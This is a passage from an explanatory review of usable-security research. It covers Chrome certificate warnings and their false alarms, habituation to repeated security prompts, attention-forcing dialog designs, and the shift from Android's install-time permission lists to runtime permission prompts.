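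| Chrome remembers an override for | Click-through rate | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|
| Until the browser restarts | 43.7% | 16.0% |
| One day | 37.0% | 15.7% |
| Three days | 33.2% | 17.4% |
| One week | 30.1% | 20.6% |
| One month | 25.6% | 25.6% |
| Three months | 24.7% | 25.9% |

Storing a user's override for longer lowered the click-through rate, but more people changed their minds when given the chance. Google chose one week because it had the lowest click-through rate among the policies that raised such regret by no more than five points. Weinberger and Felt admit that this limit was a judgment call. Chrome also discards the override early if the site later presents a valid certificate, since that could mean the user has left the network where the attack took place.

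The results support the idea that the browser's memory of earlier decisions explained part of the gap between Chrome and Firefox, but they don't show that people became more careful. Suppose users see 100 warnings and override 44. If the browser remembers earlier decisions and skips 20 of those 44, users see 80 warnings and override 24. The rate drops to 30%, as it did under the one-week policy, without anyone behaving differently. Sparing people those 20 interruptions is still worthwhile. It might also make them take the remaining warnings more seriously, but the experiment didn't test that separately.

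Chrome users overrode 70% of certificate warnings in 2013, compared with about 28% of 9.3 million warnings after Chrome adopted the policy in September 2015. Much of the drop came from the new design, and some came from not repeating the warning.

Remembering an override helps only after the user has seen one false alarm. To prevent the first one, Acer and colleagues looked for the causes in 361 million error reports that volunteers sent from Chrome between April 2016 and March 2017. Their software could identify a cause for almost two thirds of the reports. About half of these errors came from badly configured websites, and the rest from the user's device or network.

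On Windows, the most common cause was a wrong clock, which accounted for a third of all reports. If a computer's date is two months behind, a certificate issued last week appears not to be valid yet. On Android, 36% of reports involved sites that had failed to send an intermediate certificate, which links a site's own certificate to a trusted authority. Chrome could download the missing certificate on other systems, but not on Android. Hotel and airport networks also caused warnings by redirecting people to a login page whose certificate didn't match the site they had requested. Companies and schools caused more by inspecting encrypted traffic with equipment that some users' devices hadn't been set up to trust.

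Google made four changes, which Acer and colleagues expected to replace about a quarter of certificate warnings:

- Chrome now checks the time with a Google server when a certificate's dates look wrong. If the clock is the problem, it asks the user to correct it.
- Chrome on Android downloads missing intermediate certificates.
- Chrome uses a list of known login networks to recognize more of them, and then asks the user to log in. At the time of the study this was still an experiment.
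- If the certificate for www.example.com is valid only for example.com, or the other way around, Chrome sends the user to the address that works.

On Android, the share of errors caused by missing intermediate certificates fell from 36% to 3%. The clock message also worked much better than the ordinary certificate warning. People could easily set a clock even if they couldn't judge whether an attacker was on their network. Users corrected the clock before dismissing the page in 53% of reports where Chrome showed the clock message, compared with 3.9% where it showed the ordinary warning for the same problem.

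Attackers can make an attack look like an innocent fault, so each change had to avoid helping them. Users therefore can't click past the clock message and have to fix the clock to reach the site. The reports can't show how common real attacks are, because an attacker who controls the network can block the reports.

Other false alarms needed fixes from website operators. Governments ran 65 of the 100 sites whose own errors produced the most reports, so people were learning to click past warnings to reach pages such as tax payment portals. The researchers contacted three national governments about this, and the US government responded and fixed several dozen sites.

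## Experiments on repeated warnings

Chrome users were quickest to override the certificate error they saw most often, which could mean that repetition had made them less attentive. But researchers can't use records of real browsing to separate repetition from other causes, since people might also misunderstand a warning, be in a hurry, or have worked out that such warnings are usually false alarms. In an experiment, researchers can keep the wording fixed and vary how many times people have seen it.

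### How habituation works and how to measure it

As Vance, Jenkins and colleagues explain in *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), people form a mental model of a warning when they first see it. They unconsciously compare later warnings with that model and pay less attention to those that match. The resulting habituation partly wears off after a while without the warning.

Fatigue can look like habituation, but a tired person responds less to everything, while habituation affects only the repeated stimulus and things that resemble it. Researchers can therefore test for fatigue by showing something new. If the response comes back, fatigue alone doesn't explain the earlier decline.

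A reasoned decision to ignore false alarms is harder to rule out. Someone who has seen forty false alarms has good evidence that the next warning is false too, and might ignore it after reading every word. An experiment can separate this from habituation by changing only the warning's appearance, since a new color gives no reason to reconsider to a person who has concluded that the warnings are worthless.

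Bad timing can make people ignore a message even the first time they see it. The Register (2016) described a study in which about 90% of people dismissed legitimate messages that distracted them from something else. The researchers advised showing messages at natural breaks, such as the end of a video.

Researchers measure habituation in several ways. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) shows that brain areas that process images respond less to a picture the person has already seen. Eye trackers count fixations, the moments when the eye rests on one spot, and people make fewer of them when a picture is familiar. Software can record how fast people move the mouse to a button, since a faster movement suggests less reading. These are all measures of attention, and less attention isn't always harmful, because someone may glance only briefly at a familiar warning when they already know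 the right answer. To find out whether people are less protected, researchers have to look at what they decide.

### Five days in a scanner

*How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* (Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues, 2015) reported a large drop in visual processing after only the second exposure to a warning, and further drops after that. People habituated substantially less to a "polymorphic" warning, which the team designed to change its appearance, both in an fMRI experiment and in one that tracked mouse movements. *From Warning to Wallpaper* (2016), from the same research group, describes an fMRI experiment with 25 people. Of the twelve variations the group tested, four held attention best: adding a symbol, turning the background red, making the warning jiggle, and making it grow.

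Each of these experiments took place in a single session, so they couldn't show whether attention recovers overnight. Vance and colleagues therefore scanned 15 people at the same time of day on five consecutive days and tracked their eye movements. Each day the participants saw 40 security warnings four times each, mixed with pictures of ordinary software, and rated how serious each warning was. Half of the warnings always looked the same, and the other half appeared in the four variations. The researchers also added 20 new software pictures each day to tell habituation from tiredness.

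Attention fell within each session and over the week. Average fixations per viewing dropped from 9.1 on the first day to 7.35 on the fifth. Within a day, each repetition reduced fixations by about 0.31 for warnings that looked the same each time and 0.20 for those whose appearance changed, so varying the appearance slowed the decline by about a third but didn't stop it.

Overnight, people recovered about half of the attention they had lost during the day. A warning drew an average of 0.37 more eye fixations when it was first shown each day than when it was last shown the day before. By the fifth day, the recovery was no longer significant in the brain scans. Changing the warning's appearance didn't increase the recovery.

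Fifteen people is a small sample, but Vance and colleagues had calculated from a pilot study that four would be enough to detect an effect this large. That is plausible for the main result, since each person viewed hundreds of warnings. It is less reassuring for the null result on recovery, because the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit. All the participants were between 19 and 29, so the experiment also reveals little about how habituation differs among people. Participants saw 160 security warnings a day, far more than anyone sees outside a laboratory.

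### Three weeks of app permissions

Vance and colleagues then tested whether repetition also leads to worse decisions. They built an Android app store that seemed to belong to someone else, and asked students to install and rank three of its apps each weekday for three weeks, on their own phones. Before each download, the store listed the permissions the app wanted. The instructions told students to reject any app that wanted to do one of four things:

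- charge purchases to their credit card
- delete their photos
- record audio at any time
- sell their browsing data

Students had to pass a quiz on these rules before they started, so later mistakes probably didn't come from misunderstanding the rules. The instructions also warned that anyone who reviewed too many dangerous apps might lose course credit.

The analysis covered 102 students, who saw 7,248 permission lists, or 4.7 per person per weekday. Of these lists, 2,695 included a forbidden permission. Students caught 87% of these risky apps at the start but only 64% by the end. The rate fell to 55% among students whose lists always looked the same, but only to 76% among those whose lists kept changing appearance.

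This is much stronger evidence than a drop in fixations, because people made these decisions on their own phones at a realistic pace. Each additional list reduced the odds of refusing a risky app by about 2.7% if the lists looked the same, and by 1.2% if they changed. After a break of a day or more, the odds of refusal were about 2.2 times as high. The evidence for that recovery is weaker, since it only just passed a one-sided significance test and would have narrowly failed the usual two-sided one.

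Nothing bad happened to students who installed risky apps, so some may have decided that the danger wasn't real. Vance and colleagues acknowledge this but point out that it applied equally to both groups. So the 21-point gap between the groups at the end probably comes from the lists' changing appearance. The 11-point drop among students who saw changing lists could be habituation, a reasoned judgment that the apps were safe, or boredom with a three-week assignment.

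Changing a prompt's appearance also has drawbacks outside an experiment. The researchers needed 16 designs and rotated them every four days to keep them fresh. Users may also find it harder to recognize a fake prompt if genuine ones have no fixed look. Microsoft tried to reduce this problem with the secure desktop in Windows Vista.

### Habits learned from other dialogs

People may also ignore a message they have never seen because it resembles others they have dismissed. *Trained to accept?* (Böhme and Köpsell, 2010) tested variations of a consent dialog on 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. Users consented more readily the more the dialog looked like an end-user license agreement, the legal text people accept when installing software.

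Polite requests and buttons that presented the choice as voluntary made people less likely to consent, although research in social psychology had suggested the opposite. Böhme and Köpsell think politeness has a small positive effect that is outweighed by automatic responses to familiar-looking dialogs. To distinguish automatic answers from considered ones, they looked at how long people took and whether they opened the online help.

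The sample was very large and consisted of people using real software. However, Böhme and Köpsell could not control which dialogs people had seen before. Users usually have to accept license agreements, so some may have accepted the version that resembled one because they thought they had to.

In *The Fog of Warnings* (2019), Vance, Eargle and colleagues controlled how many notices people saw before a simulated Firefox message. They recruited 600 people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, to sort pictures of Batman into cartoons and photographs. After each picture, participants had to click "continue" on a notice showing their score. The Firefox message replaced this notice after the first picture for some people and after the fifteenth for others, who had by then dismissed 14 notices.

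Two of the four messages closely resembled the score notice. These were a permission prompt for the user's location and a request to install a browser add-on. The other two looked different and asked about saving a program or opening a spreadsheet that contained macros, which are small programs that can carry malware. Converting the published odds into percentages gives these approximate approval rates:

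| Message | Resembles the score notice | Approved after 1 picture | Approved after 15 pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share location | Yes | 25% | 46% |
| Install add-on | Yes | 25% | 39% |
| Save program | No | 3% | 3% |
| Open spreadsheet with macros | No | 13% | 8% |

The location result is fairly strong, but the increase for the add-on was only just significant on a one-sided test. Approval of the other two messages didn't change significantly, which suggests that people hadn't started approving everything.

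To check for fatigue, the researchers showed some participants a picture of a yellow duck instead of a Firefox message. People dismissed the duck no faster after fifteen pictures than after one, but they answered the location prompt about 1.1 seconds sooner, so tiredness doesn't explain the difference. Vance and colleagues concede that people may have learned where to click or become absorbed in the task. The duck test doesn't rule out practiced clicking, which would help most with prompts that look and work like the score notice. The four messages also differed in how dangerous they seemed, so appearance may not be the only reason two of them were unaffected.

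Whichever explanation is right, fourteen harmless notices nearly doubled the approval rate for a location prompt that people were seeing for the first time. Even if a designer limits the number of permission prompts, users may pay less attention to them after seeing notices from other software. Apple and Microsoft encourage developers to give their dialogs a consistent look, which makes software easier to learn but may make this problem worse.

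### Designs that force people to look

Designers can stop people from approving a prompt until they have dealt with the important part, instead of changing the prompt's appearance. Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues tested several ways of doing this in *Your Attention Please* (2013). One design revealed the important text gradually, another made people move the mouse across it (the "swipe" design), and another made them retype it. People could always refuse immediately.

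In the first experiment, Mechanical Turk workers reviewed online games, and one game's website appeared to require Microsoft's Silverlight software. A fake Windows installation dialog, shown to 2,277 people, named the publisher as either "Microsoft Corporation" or "Miicr0s0ft Corporation." With the ordinary dialog, 63% installed the software when the name was real and 61% when it was misspelled. When people had to retype the name, installations fell to 32% for the misspelled name but barely changed for the real one, at 60%.

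But forcing people to look at a suspicious detail doesn't ensure that they understand what it means. Of the 96 people who had to retype the misspelled name, 31 still installed the software, and 23 of those 31 could pick out the misspelling afterwards. In pilot tests, people who noticed the misspelling and installed the software anyway often said they felt safe because they had antivirus software.

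A second experiment tested a permission prompt on 573 people. With the ordinary version, 57% let a game store a cookie and 51% let it access every file on the computer. These rates fell to 23% and 7% when the prompt required retyping. Only about 30 people saw each retyping version, so the exact figures are unreliable, but the design seems to have discouraged people from approving harmless requests as well as dangerous ones.

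In the third experiment, people answered the same dialog over and over, usually for two and a half minutes, and could only click "yes." Then the text in its status field changed to say that they could finish early by clicking "no." With the ordinary dialog, 14% clicked "no" the first time the instruction appeared, and 61% never did. Yellow highlighting had worked surprisingly well in the first experiment, when people saw it once, but after repetition only 15% responded immediately, compared with between 44% and 74% for the designs that imposed a delay or required an action. Retyping had the highest rate.

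Everyone in that experiment had seen many repetitions, so it couldn't show how much attention repetition had cost. Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, in *Harder to Ignore?* (2014), therefore varied the number of exposures. With the ordinary dialog, the share of people who responded to the change fell threefold as repetition increased. The swipe and retyping designs showed no such decline. Busse, Fahl and colleagues (2019), in *Replication*, later reran the ordinary and swipe versions with the original software. These are the shares of people who followed the new instruction the first time they saw it:

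| Dialogs seen before the change | Ordinary, 2014 | Ordinary, 2019 | Swipe, 2014 | Swipe, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47% | 28% | 58% | 55% |
| 3 | 40% | 22% | 58% | 44% |
| 20 | 21% | 15% | 55% | 37% |

The replication confirmed that repetition makes people miss changes and that swiping helps, but not that swiping protects people from habituation, since the share who noticed the change fell from 55% to 37%. Busse and colleagues suggest that the population of Mechanical Turk workers may have changed between the two studies, which could explain why fewer people noticed the change in 2019.

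Repetition was only part of the problem. In the 2014 experiment, 53% of people missed the instruction after seeing the ordinary dialog once, compared with 79% of those who had seen it twenty times. So about two thirds of the failures after twenty dialogs would probably have happened with almost no repetition. Hurry is a likely cause, because people had to answer as many dialogs as possible before a timer ran out.

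Dialogs that force attention take longer to answer, though the delay shrinks with practice. In the 2019 replication, people took a median of 32 seconds to answer their first swipe dialog, compared with 9 seconds for an ordinary one. By the twentieth, the medians were 4.7 and 2.0 seconds. At those speeds, someone who answered 50 prompts a day would spend a little over two extra minutes on them. Retyping stayed slow even with practice, and Bravo-Lillo and colleagues suggested it only for decisions where a mistake would be especially serious.

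### Money at stake

In most of these experiments, a wrong answer cost people nothing. Busse and colleagues ran a further experiment with 1,236 people, in which some could earn a bonus of up to 50 cents. Each time they accepted a message signed by the University of Bonn, they gained either 2.5 or 10 cents. If they accepted one from an unknown signer, they lost everything they had accumulated. (The researchers offered everyone the full bonus afterwards.)

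The risk of losing money reduced the rate of unsafe answers by 12 to 14 percentage points, compared with a group that had no bonus. Experiments without consequences may therefore make people look more careless than they are. But people in this experiment saw their loss at once and knew which click had caused it. Someone who approves malware may not discover the damage for months, if ever, and so has less chance to learn from it.

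With the ordinary dialog, people who started with twenty harmless messages gave unsafe answers at a rate 16 percentage points higher than people who started with one. Swiping removed nearly all of that increase. This pattern looks like habituation, but the groups also differed in how common the dangerous messages were. About half of the remaining messages were dangerous for people who started with one harmless message, compared with about one in twenty for people who started with twenty. This rarity may have caused some of the extra unsafe answers.

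### When harmful requests are rare

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. A person who rarely finds anything wrong comes to expect the next item to be fine, and may stop looking sooner or need stronger evidence before raising an alarm. Habituation instead depends on how often someone has seen a stimulus, whether or not it was dangerous.

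*Hacking the Human* (Sawyer and Hancock, 2018) tested the effect in a simulated office job. Each participant handled 300 emails, of which 1%, 5% or 20% were attacks. An attack was significantly more likely to succeed when only 1% of the emails were attacks. Participants at that rate received only three attacks each, so the results are more informative about the group than about any one person.

The prevalence effect makes automatic filters less helpful than a designer would expect, because users catch a smaller share of attacks when attacks are rare. Suppose a user faces 100 attacks and catches 80. A filter then blocks 80 attacks before the user sees them, and the remaining 20 are so rare that the user's catch rate drops from 80% to 60%. Eight attacks now succeed instead of 20, so the filter is still worth having, but only four would have succeeded if the catch rate had stayed at 80%. Removing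 harmless prompts raises the catch rate, because harmful requests become a larger share of what remains.

In the app-store experiment by Vance and colleagues, 37% of the permission lists contained a forbidden permission. Harmful requests are probably much rarer on an ordinary phone, so users would tend to catch a smaller share of them than the 55% that students caught with unchanging lists. But users might catch more because they could lose real photos or money.

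## Android's permission list at installation

The permission lists in the app-store experiment by Vance and colleagues imitated Android's. From its first release in 2008 until version 6.0 in 2015, Android required people to accept all of an app's permissions before installing it.

### Declare, list, accept

Developers declared an app's permissions in its manifest, a file packaged with the app. An app that monitored incoming text messages, for example, had to declare `RECEIVE_SMS`. In Google's store, the last page before installation listed the declared permissions, and the user could accept them all or cancel. Once installed, the app could use those permissions freely, according to Android's *System Permissions*, a developer guide from that period. If it tried to do anything else that needed a permission, the attempt failed without prompting the user.

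The list had three layers. Large headings gave general categories, such as "Your personal information." Smaller labels named the permissions, such as "Read contact data." Tapping a label opened a box with details, sometimes including how a malicious app could abuse the permission.

Android 2.2 defined 134 permissions at three levels of risk. "Normal" permissions covered actions that could annoy people but not harm them, such as changing the wallpaper. "Dangerous" permissions covered actions such as spending money or reading private information. Android in effect reserved the highest level for apps that came with the phone. The installation page hid some low-risk permissions until the user tapped "See more."

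### What the list was for

The Android Open Source Project's *App security* explains why Google asked for permissions at installation. At that point, people are reading about the app, haven't yet paid for it or come to rely on it, and can still choose another. Prompts during use would slow them down and lead them to say "OK" to everything. Google also hoped that more sophisticated users would notice strange requests and point them out in public comments in the store.

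The manifest was useful even when users didn't read the list. An attacker who exploited a bug in a weather app couldn't use the app to send text messages if the developer hadn't declared that permission. The declarations were also public, so outsiders could study what apps were able to do without installing them. Pew Research Center's *Apps Permissions in the Google Play Store* (2015) examined the lists of 1,041,336 apps, collected in the summer of 2014. It found 235 different permissions, 70 of which could expose personal information. The average app required five permissions, and 83% of apps required full access to the internet.

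Declarations could also help find malware. *Choice Architecture and Smartphone Privacy*, by Egelman, Felt and Wagner, cites figures showing that 73% of malware used text messaging, compared with 3% of legitimate apps. If one app in 1,000 is malware, then about 2.4% of the apps that use text messaging are malicious, 24 times the overall rate. That would help a store decide which apps to inspect first. But if a user refused every app that uses text messaging, about 98% of the refused apps would be legitimate.

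### Who paid attention

*Android Permissions* (Felt, Ha and colleagues, 2012) tested whether the list helped ordinary users. In September 2011 the researchers surveyed 308 Android users recruited through advertisements inside apps. A month later they observed 25 others using their own phones at a coffee shop and interviewed them. The researchers introduced themselves as computer science students and did not mention their interest in security.

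Each person in the second group had to find and install an app for shopping coupons while thinking aloud. Once the permission list had gone by, the researchers asked what had been on that page. One participant had never installed an app without help, which left 24:

| During the installation | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Looked at the permissions | 4 | 17% |
| Didn't look, but knew about the list | 10 | 42% |
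| Didn't know the list existed | 10 | 42% |

With so few people, the true share who looked could plausibly be from 5% to 37%. But 17.5% of the survey respondents also said they had looked at permissions the last time they downloaded an app. This agreement makes the result more convincing because the two groups came from different places and the researchers measured attention in different ways.

Three of the ten participants who knew about the list but didn't look at it said they used to read it. Another participant had gradually stopped worrying about the location permission because so many apps requested it. Both accounts fit habituation, but they also fit a reasoned judgment that a request nearly every app makes isn't a sign of danger. Two of the people who had never noticed the list thought the page contained legal terms, like the license agreements that some of Böhme and Köpsell's dialogs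 resembled.

### What people thought the words meant

The survey also included three questions, drawn at random from a set of eleven, about what a permission allowed an app to do. Only 8 (3%) of the 302 people who answered all three got them all right. On average, people answered 21% of the questions correctly.

The strict scoring required people to select every correct choice and no wrong ones. The camera question was especially hard. All four choices were correct because any app could view or edit the photo library without permission, which the researchers themselves discovered only later. Just over half of all answers included at least one correct choice. Many people therefore knew roughly what a permission concerned but misjudged its scope.

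The headings caused much of the confusion. Permission to make phone calls appeared under "Services that cost you money," and 32% thought it let the app charge purchases to their credit card, nearly as many as the 35% who knew it could place calls. In the interviews, people read aloud and explained the permissions of an app they had recently used. Even with a familiar app, they explained an average of only 39% correctly. None of the 11 people whose app could read their contacts described that permission correctly. One thought it gave access to passwords, because the heading was about personal information.

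People also had trouble working out what an app could *not* do. When the researchers asked whether the app could send text messages without the user's knowledge, only 9 of 25 people answered correctly. One person who got it wrong had some experience as an Android developer, but didn't know that texting had its own permission and so assumed that others on the list included it. Users had to know about the permissions that weren't on the list to interpret it correctly.

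Kelley, Consolvo and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *A Conundrum of Permissions* (2012) after interviewing 20 Android users. The users generally read the permission screens but didn't understand them. They also believed that app stores tested apps and rejected bad ones, but Google did not review apps at the time, according to Felt and colleagues. The interviews didn't measure attention during an actual installation, so they don't contradict the 17% figure.

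### The minority who used it

In a 2012 discussion on a web standards mailing list, someone complained that "everyone" clicked through Android's permissions without reading them. Felt (2012) replied that about 18% of people looked at them during any given installation and about 60% looked occasionally.

Some people also acted on what they saw. In the survey, 57% said they had at some point decided against an app because of its permissions. In early 2015, Pew Research Center found that 60% of Americans who downloaded apps said they had rejected one after learning how much personal information it required. People tend to exaggerate their caution in surveys, and only 5 of the 25 interview participants (20%) could give details of such a decision. The interview figure is probably closer to the truth, though it comes from a small group. Two of the five understood permissions very poorly, so they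 may have rejected the wrong apps.

Five participants, again 20%, understood permissions reasonably well and paid attention to them at least some of the time. None of the five had formal technical training. Felt and colleagues suggested that such people could protect everyone else by writing reviews. Nearly all participants read reviews while choosing the coupon app, and six had learned about permissions from user reviews or news articles.

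Relying on reviews could work well for popular apps. *Curbing Android Permission Creep* (Vidas, Christin and Cranor) reports that users were outraged when the makers of Angry Birds added a permission to send text messages. The alarm was false, since the game needed the permission for a new way of paying. Enough people noticed the new line to make trouble for a large developer, but they couldn't tell from the list what the permission was for. Reviews do less for obscure apps and for the first people who install any app. Pew found that 47% of apps had fewer than 500 installations.

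### Why the design failed

The list came slightly too late, though Google's argument about timing was reasonable. By the time users saw it, they had searched, compared descriptions and reviews, and picked an app. To compare permissions, they had to go back, open another app's page and start installing that app.

To make comparison easy, Egelman and colleagues showed 483 people four similar apps side by side. The cheapest, at $0.49, requested access to the internet, location and microphone, while the most expensive, at $1.99, requested only the internet. A quarter of participants chose the most expensive app, the same share that random choice would produce, but they named permissions as an influence more often than anything else. Those who chose the cheapest app mostly named cost. In a second experiment, 353 Android users saw a single app and said how much they would have to be paid to use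 it. They asked for more if the app could access their contacts, but access to their location or photos made no detectable difference. Both experiments measured what people said they would do, and the researchers regard the results as upper bounds.

Developers also couldn't edit the permission descriptions to explain why their apps needed each permission. Vidas and colleagues give the example of a battery monitor that requested location, Bluetooth, internet access and much else. The app might have been collecting data for advertisers, or its developer might have made a mistake, but users couldn't tell from the list.

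People also could not refuse only the permission that bothered them. Someone who wanted the battery monitor but not the location tracking had to accept both or do without. Felt and colleagues advised against letting users refuse individual permissions until people understood them better, because the choice would make the screen more complicated without giving users real control. That objection is stronger for a list of technical labels at installation than for a request that appears next to the feature that needs it, as requests have since Android 6.0.

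About a third of the 940 apps tested in *Android Permissions Demystified* (Felt, Chin and colleagues, 2011) requested at least one permission they didn't need. The researchers built a tool that compared an app's declared permissions with the system functions it called. More than half of the apps with unnecessary permissions had just one, and 6% had more than four.

Much of this excess came from developers' confusion about which permissions their apps needed. Android's documentation listed permission requirements for 78 functions, but the researchers' tests found 1,259 functions that required permissions. A developer whose app crashed for lack of a permission might add several until it worked. Some of the excess arose because the permissions were often too broad. Vidas and colleagues point out that an internet radio app that needed only one web address had to request access to the whole network.

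Android developers also had less reason to drop unnecessary permissions than Windows developers had to fix their programs under User Account Control, where a fix could remove the prompt. Dropping one permission only shortened a list that most customers didn't read, and the installation page still appeared.

### Choosing a mechanism for each permission

Android used an installation list for nearly everything, while the iPhone at the time used runtime dialogs for two permissions, location and notifications. In *How to Ask For Permission*, Felt and colleagues argued that platforms should instead choose a mechanism for each permission separately. They ranked four mechanisms by how little attention they demand from the user:

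1. **Automatic grant.** The app gets the permission without a prompt. The phone records which app did what, so the user can undo a change or remove an app that misbehaves.
2. **Trusted interface element.** The system supplies a button or picker inside the app, and using it grants the permission. A photo picker, for example, gives the app only the photos the user selects.
3. **Runtime dialog.** A prompt interrupts the user when the app needs the permission.
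4. **Install-time list.** The user approves the permission in advance.

A designer finds the right one by asking up to five questions. Here is how they apply to recording sound with the microphone, an example Felt and colleagues used when presenting the work, and to the earlier example of a security app that deletes the text messages on a stolen phone:

| Question | Recording sound | Deleting texts after a theft |
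|---|---|---|
| Can the user easily undo the action? | No | No |
| Would abuse be merely annoying? | No | No |
| Did the user start the action? | Yes → trusted button | No |
| Can the user alter the action? | – | No |
| Must it work without immediate approval? | – | Yes → install-time list |

Secret recording is serious, and a user can't take back a recording once an app has sent it somewhere, so the system shouldn't grant permission to record automatically. But people normally record by pressing a button. If the system draws that button, pressing it expresses consent and no extra prompt is necessary. Deleting the texts on a missing phone is also serious and irreversible, but the owner can't press a button or answer a runtime dialog on it, so the app needs approval in advance. If it didn't need advance approval, it would use a runtime dialog.

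By contrast, changing the wallpaper passes the first question and vibrating the phone passes the second, so both are granted automatically. To judge which abuses are merely annoying, the designers drew on a survey in which 3,115 smartphone users rated how upset they would be about 99 risks (Egelman and Wagner, 2012, *I've Got 99 Problems, But Vibration Ain't One*).

Felt and colleagues applied the procedure to 83 permissions from several phone and web platforms. They assigned 55% to automatic grants, 23% to trusted interface elements, 16% to runtime dialogs and 6% to the installation list. The first two groups, more than three quarters of the permissions, would need no separate prompt. They then tried the 20 most popular free iPhone apps and estimated that a user would see an average of 0.25 runtime dialogs per app, and no more than one for any app.

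These numbers show that the scheme could greatly reduce interruptions, but the researchers didn't test whether people would make better decisions. Popular iPhone apps were also an easy case, because most already used elements such as photo pickers.

Some permissions don't fit into one row of the procedure. Most apps take a photo when the user presses a button, but a cycling app might take one every mile. Felt and colleagues would make the cycling app use a trusted video button, with a notification that flashes until the app has finished. Developers who can choose between mechanisms may also request permissions they could avoid. Android already let apps send a text through a trusted screen without any permission, but many developers declared the permission anyway, sometimes because they wanted to design their own screen.

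The procedure also covers only an app's access to data, not what happens to the data afterwards. A trusted button can ensure that the user meant to make a recording, but the app may still send it to an advertiser. Felt named this as an unsolved problem when an audience member asked whether designers now had all the tools they needed (Farrow and Walls, 2012, *7th USENIX Workshop on Hot Topics in Security (HotSec ’12)*).

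## Runtime permissions on Android and iOS

In 2012, iOS 6 extended the iPhone's runtime prompts to contacts, calendars and photos. Apple never used an installation list like Android's, and Android 6.0 adopted Apple's model in 2015. The system prompts the user when an app first requests a kind of data, then normally applies the answer to that app's later requests until the user changes it in the settings. Researchers call this "ask-on-first-use."

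The change fixed two problems with the list. Users can refuse one permission and keep the app, and the prompt appears while they are doing something that may explain the request. But they see only the first request, and their answer may cover thousands of later ones.

### Contextual integrity

Under contextual integrity, a theory of privacy developed by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, a flow of information is acceptable when it fits the norms of its setting. Patients expect their doctor to send test results to a specialist but not to their employer. On a phone, the relevant facts include the kind of data, the role of the app, and the circumstances of the request.

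Ask-on-first-use accounts for the app and the kind of data but not the circumstances. Suppose someone opens a bus app, taps "nearest stop" and allows access to their location. If the app reads their location again at three in the morning to help advertisers, the app and the data are the same, but the norms are different. The user's first answer either permits or blocks both uses, so according to the theory, one answer per app is too coarse.

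The theory doesn't specify what the norms are, so researchers who apply it to phones mostly ask users what they expected or would have allowed. Their answers are a practical substitute, but users can be wrong about what an app needs, and they may come to expect practices they would object to if they thought about them.

### What apps read in a week

Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues (2015) studied how often apps use data in circumstances the user can't see. For *Android Permissions Remystified*, they gave 36 people modified Android phones to use as their main phones for a week. The recruitment advertisement didn't mention privacy or security. The phones still had the installation list, so apps could use their permissions freely.

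The phones logged 27 million uses of permissions. Only a quarter occurred while the person was using the app or had another sign that it was running, such as music or a notification, and 60% occurred with the screen off. Many of these were trivial, such as checking for an internet connection. The researchers therefore counted separately how often apps actually obtained sensitive data or sent a text message. These are averages per person per day:

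| Action | App visible | App not visible |
|---|---|---|
| Getting the user's location | 758 | 3,881 |
| Reading text messages | 378 | 72 |
| Reading browser history | 12 | 2 |
| Sending text messages | 7 | 1 |

This adds up to one event every 17 seconds, far too often to prompt the user each time. In 77% of cases, the user had no sign that the app was running. Android showed an icon when an app used GPS, but apps usually got the location from cell towers, nearby Wi-Fi networks or saved results, so the icon appeared for only 0.04% of location requests.

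The phones also sometimes took screenshots when apps used sensitive permissions. At the end of the week, participants looked at their screenshots, learned what the app had accessed, and said whether they would have prevented it. They would have blocked 149 of 423 requests (35%), and 30 of the 36 participants would have blocked at least one. They would have blocked 29% of requests made while the app was visible and 43% of those made in the background. In about half of the cases they wanted to block, participants thought the app didn't need the data. "I don't know why my alarm clock needs to know where I am," one said. In about a third of the cases, they considered the data private.

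Wijesekera and colleagues concluded that asking only on first use, as the iPhone did, was not appropriate. A user might reasonably allow the first request and then be surprised that the app kept reading the data in other situations.

Their counts are strong evidence about what apps did in 2014, but the 35% is harder to interpret. Participants were judging past events, so no feature stopped working when they chose to block. Some probably didn't realize why an app needed the data. Nobody answered a first-use prompt, so the study couldn't show how often such an answer would have been wrong later.

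### Testing first-use answers against later ones

A second study, *The Feasibility of Dynamically Granted Permissions* (Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues, 2017), tested this directly with data collected in early 2016 from 131 people over an average of 32 days. About once a day, the phone told the person that an app had just accessed something and asked whether they would have allowed it. The answer had no effect on the app. People wanted to deny 60% of the 4,224 requests they judged.

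The researchers then simulated several policies. For ask-on-first-use, they took a person's first answer about an app and a permission, assumed the phone would reuse it, and checked it against that person's later answers. They also divided people into "Defaulters" (53% of the sample), who denied less than 10% or more than 90% of requests, and "Contextuals" (47%), who fell in between and whose answers depended partly on whether the app was visible.

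| Policy | Everyone | Contextuals | Defaulters | Prompts per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow everything, as after an installation list | 25% | 44% | 6% | 0 |
| Ask on first use | 85% | 64% | 93% | 12 |
| Ask on first use, separately for visible and invisible apps | 83% | 64% | 93% | 16 |
| Predict answers, after up to 12 first-use prompts | 97% | about 80% | nearly 100% | up to 12 |

The percentages are median accuracies, where accuracy is how often the policy matched what the person wanted. The figure of about 80% is calculated from the reported 43% reduction in errors.

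The last policy used a machine-learning model trained first on other people's answers and then on the new user's. Its inputs were the permission the app requested, whether the app was visible, the time of day, and how often the user had denied similar requests. Across all users, its error rate was 3.2%, compared with 15.4% for ask-on-first-use.

First-use answers were more accurate than the 2015 objection would suggest. They matched most later answers and were much closer to people's wishes than allowing everything. But for nearly half of the participants, they were wrong about a third of the time. People were more likely to deny requests from apps they couldn't see, but asking about those requests separately didn't help, because visibility alone isn't enough to predict an individual answer.

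The 97% is less impressive than it looks, because someone who denies nearly everything is easy to predict. Predictions for Contextuals were wrong about one time in five. The predictions also relied on the assumption that app developers wouldn't try to manipulate them. A dishonest developer could have an app wait for circumstances in which users usually say yes.

The 85% figure for ask-on-first-use may be too high. Android also shows a prompt when an app's request reveals no sensitive data, such as a check of which location services the phone has, and the user's answer then covers later requests that do reveal it. In earlier data from Wijesekera and colleagues, 79% of first requests revealed no sensitive data, so they treat their 85% estimate as an upper bound.

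### How people answer real prompts

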